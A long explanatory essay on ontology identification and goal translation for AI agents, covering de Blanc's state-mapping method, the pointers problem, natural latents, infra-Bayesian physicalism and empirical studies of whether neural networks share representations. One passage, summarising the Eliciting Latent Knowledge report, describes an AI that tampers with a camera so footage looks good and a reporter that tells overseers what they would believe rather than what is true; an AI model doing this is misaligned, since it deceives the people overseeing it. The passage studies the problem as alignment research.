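A realistic agent would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when studying airflow and in terms of atoms when studying chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems of varying difficulty. One broad category is changes in how finely the model describes the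 world.

### Carrying a goal across a map

De Blanc considers an agent with an old model, in which its programmers stated its goal, and a new one that it now believes. He looks for a map between their states that depends only on the structure of the models and not on the names of the states. If the two models have exactly the same structure, the map should match them perfectly, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. The method has five steps:

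1. Write each model as a finite set of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models must have the same actions and observations.
2. Introduce two probabilistic maps. The map φ turns each new state into a distribution over old states, and φ⁻¹ turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not exactly undo φ.
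3. Use each model to simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, translate the current state with φ, take the action in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. Do the same in the other direction.
4. Choose the two maps that make these simulations, and the predicted observations, as accurate as possible. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, this means minimising the total KL divergence

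   Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹),

   where each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ maps it to.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for good maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. The search led to several local optima, and the best map from ten runs is shown below. The last column shows what would have happened to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

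| New square | Corresponding old squares | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays intact, and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. The alternative goal becomes slightly blurred, but an agent with that goal would still have a definite favourite square.

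De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the two ends but not of the new middle square. The middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. The simulation is also poor there. A step right from the middle takes the agent to square 4, but the prediction by way of the old model gives square 4 a probability of 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50.

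He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous. A further question is whether to keep uncertainty about which model is right separate from uncertainty about the state of the world. We could instead have one large model, assign utilities to some of its states, and ask the agent to generalise to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

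### When no good map exists

The method always produces a map, even if the new model has nothing that corresponds to the goal. Suppose a caretaker believes a ghost lives in the attic and wants it to be happy. In her model, the ghost is happy after she leaves an offering and sad after she doesn't, though she never observes any difference. Her new model has no ghost and only one state.

The map has to turn this one state into "happy" with some probability p and "sad" with probability 1 − p. The old model predicts with certainty that an offering leads to "happy", but simulating it in the new model gives this a probability of p. This mismatch adds log₂(1/p) bits to the total for each of the two starting states. Leaving no offering adds log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits for each. The total is smallest when p is one half, where it is 4 bits. The new model's only state then has a utility of 0.5 whatever the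 caretaker does, so she no longer has a reason to choose one action over another.

Indifference may be the right response to learning that there are no ghosts. But the method doesn't detect that the goal has disappeared, and the size of the error doesn't show it either. The corridor map preserves the goal perfectly, yet its total error by the same measure is about 10 bits. The corridor involves more predictions, but the average errors are similar, at 0.37 bits per prediction for the corridor and 0.44 for the ghost.

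A harmless change can also produce an error. If the old states are an exact coarse-graining of the new ones, like "running" and "idle" for the four-state machine in an earlier section, a goal such as "keep the machine running" carries over without loss. The old model still can't predict which of the two running states comes next, so the total error can't reach zero.

A translation can have zero error and still be wrong. Suppose an agent's model contains two rooms that look the same, and its only action is to walk from one to the other. The agent wants to be in the first room. If its new model has the same structure, we can match the rooms in two ways, both with zero error, and one of them reverses the goal. We might have been able to use the labels to choose between them, but the method is designed to ignore labels.

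### Values that depend on latent variables

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the same difficulty for an AI system that is trying to help a person. He models the person, in simplified form, as an agent that maximises expected utility and has a Bayes net as its world-model. Most variables in the net are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes, so their utility functions mostly have latent variables as inputs.

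These inputs are hard to specify. They can't be complete descriptions of the physical world, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also can't be the person's own estimates, because someone who wants her friends to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. She may even care about people she will never meet, and she may never calculate the variables for their happiness.

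Several natural ways to learn a person's values therefore fail. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, she may overlook a massacre that doesn't appear in the pictures. The AI could conclude that she objects only to massacres that reach the news. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she can't work out all their consequences, and some actions may not fit her model, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's. It also can't learn from her behaviour how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

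The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's head, and to say what "correspond" means. It can't always be solved, since probably nothing corresponds to "ghost" or "perpetual motion machine". "Tree" is more promising, because trees form a repeated pattern, and even an alien with a very different world-model could notice that examining one tree helps it to predict others. Wentworth concludes that if the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better one, the things the person values may have no definition.

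### What a translation guarantee adds

The translation theorem for natural latents solves part of this problem. Suppose a goal refers to a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas. If a new model meets the theorem's conditions, which include making the same predictions about the observables, the goal is still a function of the new model's units, even if none of them is called temperature. The theorem applies to an agent that learns what its old concepts are made of while its everyday predictions stay the same.

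But agents often change their models because the old predictions were wrong. An agent that starts at the left of its corridor and moves right three times expects to see the right end. In the longer corridor, it doesn't see the end, so the two models make different predictions about observables and the theorem no longer applies. The broken communication channel from the section on natural latents shows that two models can have very different natural latents even when their probabilities differ only slightly.

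Many things people value may not be natural latents. A stranger's happiness, for example, may leave few traces that others can observe, and we may be unable to recover it from any one of them.

Another problem is that a translation that works for prediction may fail when the agent uses it to choose actions. The theorem limits the average uncertainty about the old concept under the current probabilities. If 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain, the agent's best guess about the old concept is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. But an agent that pursues a goal changes those probabilities, and it may bring about the situations in which the guess is wrong.

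Carbon-14 is a case of this kind. It has the same six protons as the most common form of carbon, but two more neutrons. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so whether it counts as carbon makes almost no difference to the average. But it could make a large difference to an agent that can manufacture carbon-14 in bulk. *Ontology identification* compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe minds in terms of their parts, we have to decide how to value a mind with some of the parts but not others. Our old concept of a person doesn't settle this, so rebinding a goal can require a new value judgement.

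### Finding the old units in the new model

One way to find diamonds in an unfamiliar model is to look for their structure. *Ontology identification* describes a search for things that each consist of six of one kind of particle, six of a second kind and six of a third, all near each other, and that each bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This describes carbon without using any names, so the agent could repeat the search whenever its model changes. However, the description already excludes the edge case of carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

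Another way is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both methods need a model that we can read. An agent like AIXI can use any program that predicts its observations as a hypothesis, and an arbitrary program has no list of objects or causes to search. We might therefore allow only hypotheses written in a transparent language, such as Bayes nets that extend over time. But the problem may remain, because the best Bayes net could simulate some other, unreadable program.

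The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure. But its instructions have to say what a programmer is, and an ontology change can affect that concept too. If the instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, an agent whose new world-model contains only quantum fields may not know whom to ask.

A similar problem arises between a trained AI system and the people who oversee it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by choosing actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the footage will look fine, but the network that predicts it must represent the tampering. The researchers want to train a "reporter" to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter might translate the network's variables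 into human ones, or it might work out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so training on those cases may produce either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model and a human's. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that favouring simple reporters could rule out the honest one, which translates the network's variables, because it may have to translate from a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on the problem, writes that there is still no sure way to recover what a model knows and its overseers don't, and the problem appears to remain open in 2026.

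### Stating goals in terms of computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel state an agent's goal from the start in terms that all of its hypotheses share, so the goal doesn't have to be translated after every ontology change. Each hypothesis can describe physics using atoms, fields or anything else, but the list of programs it covers is fixed. The goal is defined in terms of what each program outputs and which programs the universe runs.

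A universe can run a program without containing a computer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of multiplying 7 by 9. A universe runs this computation if anything in it depends on the answer, such as a calculator's display or the number of items in a 7 by 9 grid.

The theory uses infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when we can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. We can never assume this for an agent that is part of the universe, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected loss across the set is lowest.

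Kosoy and Appel considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to the units of the agent's goal, much as de Blanc does. They rejected this because it makes some absurd hypotheses too simple. "If all the paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles" is a short addition to a hypothesis that already has a map to paperclips, but it would be extremely long if written in terms of quantum fields. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would take it too seriously.

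The bridge transform is a construction for working out which programs a universe runs. Let Γ be the set of possible "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program. A hypothesis Θ is a set of joint distributions over Γ and a set of physical states Φ. (The probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.) The transform adds a third variable, α, which is the set of computational universes that are physically indistinguishable. A program runs if every universe in α assigns it the same output.

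A distribution θ over triples (y, α, x), where y is the true computational universe and x is the physical state, belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- y is always a member of α.
- Take any rule s that replaces each computational universe with another (or with itself). If we replace y with s(y), discard the cases where s(y) isn't in α, and then ignore α, the result belongs to Θ.

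In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ discards the excluded cases and pr drops α. The idea is that if physics doesn't depend on a program's output, we should be able to change the output without contradicting the hypothesis.

For example, suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on:

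| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Most that could happen without running the program | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the output is 0. Any probability we assign to "the program isn't running" must still fit the hypothesis if we change the output to 1. That probability can therefore be at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with the lamp off, or 0.3 in total. This limit would be zero if the lamp always showed the output and one if the lamp didn't depend on the output.

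The agent has to be uncertain about the output in a way that no single probability distribution can express. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

### Diamonds as computations

The agent's loss function can depend on the true computational universe and on which programs run. To define a goal about diamonds, someone chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and writes a program that simulates it. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. The goal keeps its meaning however often the agent changes its own theory of physics, because the bridge transform checks each new hypothesis for the same computations. Two agents' goals are also defined over the same domain, so we can ask whether the goals are identical without first matching the agents'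 concepts.

Some of the original difficulty remains in choosing the theory. Kosoy and Appel say that defining diamond by its visible properties and defining it by its molecules might give the same results in our universe but different results in others, and that neither definition is the single right choice. They also don't know how to handle a theory that involves chance. If the chosen theory is only approximately true, it isn't obvious that our universe runs the theory's exact computations.

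The definition also seems to let the agent satisfy its goal without making any real diamonds, because a computer that simulates a universe full of diamonds runs the relevant computations. Someone who thinks that value lies in computations may accept that a simulated mind counts, but it is harder to accept that a simulated diamond does.

### The monotonicity principle and its repair

The bridge transform can show that a program is definitely running but never that it definitely isn't. In the lamp example, 0.3 is only an upper limit, and the program might be running for certain. Kosoy and Appel designed the transform this way because a closer look at the physical world could always reveal a small feature that depends on the program.

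This restricts what the agent can want. Suppose it assigns a loss of 0 to an empty universe and a loss of 10 to one that runs a painful computation. Because the agent can never rule out the painful computation and prepares for the worst case, it treats both universes as having a loss of 10. In effect, running more programs can never make things worse, a constraint called the monotonicity principle.

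Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best, with each single experience somewhere in between. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For an unselfish agent, adding another world can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

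Kosoy and Appel suggest several replies. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require it. The formalism may be wrong. People who rank some outcomes below death may be assigning some probability to an afterlife, because an agent that has never died can't be sure what death is like. Or perhaps we should accept the principle even though it is odd. About a year later, Kosoy still thought that every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

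In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a fix, with mathematics by Kosoy. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts with the distributions from the old one in which as few programs as possible are running, and adds only what is needed to keep the result consistent when outputs change. A program therefore counts as not running unless the hypothesis implies that it must run. In the lamp example, 0.3 becomes the probability that the program isn't running, instead of an upper limit on it. An agent can now consistently prefer an empty universe to a painful one, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation only by its best-off copy.

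Learning more should only rule out possibilities, as it does under the original transform, but under the repaired, conservative transform it can also add one. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2 and there is only one possible physical state. If the agent has no idea what the output is, the conservative transform rules out that the program is running, because nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent's hypothesis is instead that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which was ruled out before.

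The theory also doesn't explain how a physicalist agent would learn. Such an explanation would need regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while learning compared with one that already knew the best policy. The theory shows how an agent could state its goal in these terms, but without regret bounds we have no guarantee that it would learn enough about its universe to achieve that goal.

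## Checking the theories against trained neural networks

Neural networks are the easiest learners to examine, because researchers can train many of them and record every internal value, including the activations, which are the values a network computes for a given input. Wentworth and Lorell motivate their theory partly with reports of agreement between networks.

The translation theorem has a proof, so it doesn't need an experiment. What needs testing is whether trained networks meet its conditions and use natural latents as their units. A direct test might have three steps:

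1. Choose two networks that predict the same observables about equally well. Ideally they would have learned from different data about the same environment, so that they don't just share the quirks of one data set.
2. Find candidate variables in the first network's activations, and measure their mediation and redundancy errors.
3. Check whether the second network also represents the variables with small errors, and whether it is less likely to represent those with large errors.

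Without the comparison in the last step, we couldn't credit the theory for a match between two networks, since they might share all their variables for some other reason. We could test condensation by checking whether networks match each other best when their internal variables have a low conditioned score. Most existing experiments measure only whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar, which is a looser standard.

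### Which inputs count as similar

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It treats a representation as a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers, and compares representations by the similarities they give between pairs of inputs, K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

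"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it finds the ten other images that the vision model places closest. It then finds the ten other captions that the language model places closest to that image's caption, and counts how many of them belong to those ten images. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were also more similar to each other.

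Huh and colleagues suggest that each extra task rules out some representations, and that larger models are more likely to be able to express the ones that remain. They accept that different senses may prevent full convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Experiments on model stitching come closer to testing translation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then check whether the combination still works. A single linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model, which could then caption images. This shows that the map carries over the information needed for the task, but not that the two networks divide that information into the same units. In one early study, the first layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, which is discouraging if we hope that a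 concept like "dog" will translate as well as one like "edge".

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. Some scores rise by chance when activations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so their best match is likely to be higher by chance.

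Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then recalculates the best match many times. A high percentile of these shuffled scores becomes the threshold, and the corrected score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if this is negative.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. One measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole table of similarities. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure, the overlap of nearest neighbours, kept a correlation near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

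But the correction can also create a misleading trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model now looks worse. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction reversed the trend in CKA for the LLaMA-1 family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

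### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

A nearest neighbour among 1,024 images may not be very near. In Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the researchers repeated the comparison with many more images to choose from:

| | 1,024 images | 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

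With 1,024 images, the vision model and the language model agreed on 1.35 of the ten neighbours on average. With 15 million, they agreed on about one neighbour for every twelve images, but two vision models still agreed with each other as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to ten neighbours being a smaller share of a larger collection. Better language models had tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off for recent models.

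Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

This is roughly what the redundancy condition predicts. We can recover "car" from either the picture or the caption, but a caption rarely mentions the pose. However, Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement, so missing information in the captions probably isn't the whole explanation.

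Networks may also agree on relations without agreeing on distances. Suppose one network places a sparrow, a robin and a shark at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. Each animal has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distances have different proportions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a local measure and a global one. The global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Both networks in the example have the same tree, which links the sparrow to the robin and the robin to the shark.

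After the correction for chance, better models had more neighbours and tree links in common. The trend weakened when You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. But this weighting is strict, since even at the middle of their three settings, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37.

The trees are also less independent as evidence than they appear, because every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but the study did not establish a trend as models grew.

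Two learners can represent the same world with different distances between items. Shi and colleagues prove this in a small mathematical model, where both learners learn which items tend to occur together but have different training objectives. As their data grow, the learners come to rank all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves still differ. With one choice of settings, squared distances of 1 and 2 for one learner correspond to 1.26 and 1.73 for the other. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, and several of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed for trained networks that didn't meet those assumptions.

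### Shared reality or shared data?

Networks might learn similar features because their training data come from the same human sources. One critic of the convergence hypotheses points out that photographs, captions and computer code all record the world at a human scale, with instruments people designed and subjects people chose. Different networks do learn similar edge detectors, but these are close to the mathematically best way to encode small image patches. The critic finds much less evidence for a shared "dog" or "tree" detector, and suspects that researchers notice the features that match and overlook the confusing ones that don't.

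A defender could reply that networks will converge once they learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The critic answers that all of this data still comes from human measurements. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and networks trained on more data might similarly learn several ontologies instead of one.

This objection doesn't affect the translation theorem, which already assumes that the agents agree on some observables. But it weakens the case for expecting an alien, or a machine with very different sensors, to share our concepts. To test whether they would, we would need to compare networks trained on data that differ in scale and source.

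*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares world models of the same environment, which is closer to the theories' own setting. It reports evidence that the representations converge, but within limits that depend on the networks' architecture, which suggests that the environment alone doesn't determine the representation.

Others accept that networks align but question the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that no sensor records two different events the same way. This is clearly false of cameras and caption writers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying what a representation does for the system that uses it. That would also be more relevant to whether something is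 a concept in the sense used here.

### Why similar distances don't give us the units

Two networks could agree perfectly about distances and still use different units. Suppose one network represents the two coins from the first section with two numbers, one per coin, where heads is +1 and tails is −1. Another network stores the sum and the difference of these numbers, each divided by √2. This is a rotation, so every distance stays the same. But the first network has a unit for each coin, while the second has a unit that is zero exactly when the coins match.

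Training may not determine which rotation a network uses. If a network multiplies its representation h by a final matrix W, we can replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, without changing the output. Shi and colleagues study a simple linear network of this kind, trained to reproduce its input. Two training runs on the same data can produce different distances between representations, and more data doesn't fix this. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the distances agree. It doesn't determine the rotation, because rotating the representation doesn't change the penalty.

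Real networks are less symmetric, since most apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Individual neurons can therefore provide evidence about units. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in various vision models. These are better evidence for shared units than nearest neighbours are, although a network may contain many other neurons with no counterpart in other models.

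### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. In a common version, training minimises

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (total of the amounts used),

where λ sets how strongly the method favours using few directions.

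This preference can lead to the wrong units. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding a "red" direction and a "square" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. A dictionary with separate entries for "red" and "square" uses an amount of 1 of each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with a single entry for "red square" uses only √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the combined entry has the lower total. With three colours and three shapes, separate entries take up six places and combined ones nine, so the units a dictionary learns can depend on its size.

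Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence of this in language models. They added entries from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many could be broken down further. An entry for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Entries in the larger dictionaries therefore weren't basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for another method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

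Results can vary even when the dictionary size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point for training. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared about 30% of them.

Song and colleagues (2025) replied in a position paper that researchers should treat consistency as a goal and that better design choices can improve it. They reached a consistency score of 0.80 on language-model activations, where 1 means the entries of two runs match perfectly. This answers part of the objection, but two runs could both learn "red square" and still miss "red".

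These methods assume that all the data come from a shared latent space in which only a few variables are active at a time, as *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes explicit. If that isn't true, there may be no unique dictionary to find. The results above therefore count against one way of extracting units, but they don't show that networks have no such units. Sparse autoencoders also aren't designed to minimise mediation and redundancy errors, so the results don't test natural latents directly.

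### Networks trained on a known process

With real data, we don't know which latent variables a network should find. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data from a hidden Markov process, in which a hidden state changes at random and determines the probability of each visible symbol. An ideal observer can't see the state but can track the probability of each possible state. These probabilities are called its belief state.

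For example, suppose the friend with the two bags now tosses one coin at a time and switches bags with probability 0.1 after each toss. After one head, we should believe with probability 0.9 that the coin came from the heads bag. Because the friend may then switch bags, the probability that the next coin comes from the heads bag is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If that coin also lands heads, our belief that it came from the heads bag rises to 0.98. If it lands tails, our belief drops to 0.34. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions about all future tosses, so they belong to the same causal state.

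In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states formed a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

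In another process, some belief states gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network still represented these states differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this. The network had therefore learned more about the future than predicting the next symbol seemed to require.

This is a stronger test than comparing two networks because the theory specified the pattern in advance. But the researchers had to know the correct beliefs to fit the linear map. The experiment shows that the network contains the information in a simple form. It does not identify which units the network itself uses.

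In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues (2026) studied the units in which a network stores its beliefs. If the data come from several processes at once, a network could store one belief about their combined state or a separate belief about each process. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so a combined belief needs 242 numbers, whereas separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

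When the processes were independent given what the network had seen, transformers stored their beliefs about each process in directions at right angles to one another. Early in training, they favoured this arrangement even when the processes weren't quite independent and it made their predictions worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that networks divide a world into parts, and it resembles what Garrabrant's factored sets and condensation would lead us to hope for. However, the processes are artificial, and the researchers chose how to divide them.

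### Selection pressure on interfaces

Wentworth's hope that different training processes will lead to the same interfaces, from the first section, rests on an argument about how many settings work. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* imagines two electronic components in a row, which training adjusts until the pair passes on a 0 or a 1 correctly. The voltages that stand for 0 and 1 between the components form an interface. Once we fix the interfaces, we can choose each component's settings separately:

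H(all settings | interfaces) = H(first component's settings | its two interfaces) + H(second component's settings | its two interfaces).

Here H is the logarithm of the number of settings that work. The post's educated guess is that training will probably find interfaces for which H is close to its maximum, because many more settings produce them.

We can work this out for a small case. Let there be ten voltages, from 0 to 9, and let each component be a table that gives an output for every input. Inputs of 0 to 2 mean logical 0, and inputs of 7 to 9 mean logical 1. The final output must be 0 or 1 for a logical 0, and 8 or 9 for a logical 1. The interface in the middle reserves the same number of voltages for each logical value:

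| Voltages per value | Settings for first component | Settings for second component | Settings for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 400 million | 4.0 trillion |
| 2 | 640,000 | 16 million | 10.2 trillion |
| 3 | 7.3 million | 640,000 | 4.7 trillion |
| 4 | 41 million | 25,600 | 1.0 trillion |

A wider interface gives the first component more freedom but constrains the second more, and reserving two voltages per value allows the most settings overall. In a later summary, Wentworth says that a certain entropic quantity is near its minimum, not its maximum. This is consistent with the result above if he means the information needed to narrow all possible settings down to those that work, which is 23.2 bits for two voltages per value and 24.6 bits for one.

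But there are 1,260 ways to choose two voltages for 0 and two others for 1, and all of them allow the same number of settings, so counting settings predicts the width of the interface but not which voltages it uses. At best, different training runs would agree up to a relabelling of the voltages.

Wentworth says that the premise might be false, and a commenter on the post offers a reason: real networks rarely have spare capacity, because they can always use more of it to predict their data slightly better, if only by memorising examples. Few settings might then be compatible with everything a network has learned. Some freedom always remains, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, but it doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so we can't learn anything about the network's concepts from it.

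The commenter suggests counting settings separately for each input. Most inputs don't require the network to know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the part that stores this fact could vary without changing the output for those inputs. We might then find a network's facts and skills by looking for parts that can often vary together. The post has no experiment to test either version.

### Measuring the errors directly

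None of these network studies measures mediation errors, redundancy errors or condensation scores on activations. For natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell's iris calculation comes closest, but its mediation error was zero by assumption. Wentworth's work on an image generator was unpublished. For condensation, the comparison of models for 36 artificial points comes closest.

One obstacle is the amount of data needed. The number of combinations grows as fast with neurons as it did with coins in the first section, and a layer of a language model can have thousands of neurons. Any practical measurement would therefore have to make assumptions about the distribution, as the iris program did, and those assumptions could hide the errors we want to measure.

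Researchers also disagree about whether to apply the theories to language models. In *Condensation*, Demski suggests treating a network's activations as given variables and condensing them into more interpretable features. He also suggests designing new networks to resemble condensations. One commenter thinks sparse autoencoders may impose too much structure, and would rather compress the activations more freely. Another points out that some AI memory systems already store documents with tags, so a condensation-inspired design could make it easier to see why a model retrieved a document.

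A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents takes the opposite view, saying that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. The commenter uses "we" when describing the research plan, so is presumably Wentworth or Lorell. They would rather work out the core theory of agency before putting it into practice, but don't explain what goes wrong if someone tries earlier.

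We could choose the wrong given variables. If we rotate a layer's activations, as in the example of the two coins, we get different givens and may get different concepts. A poor result on a language model could then mean that the theory is wrong, we chose the wrong givens, or our estimates were too rough. Small transformers trained on known processes seem a better place to start, because researchers can calculate the true errors and compare them with what the network learned.
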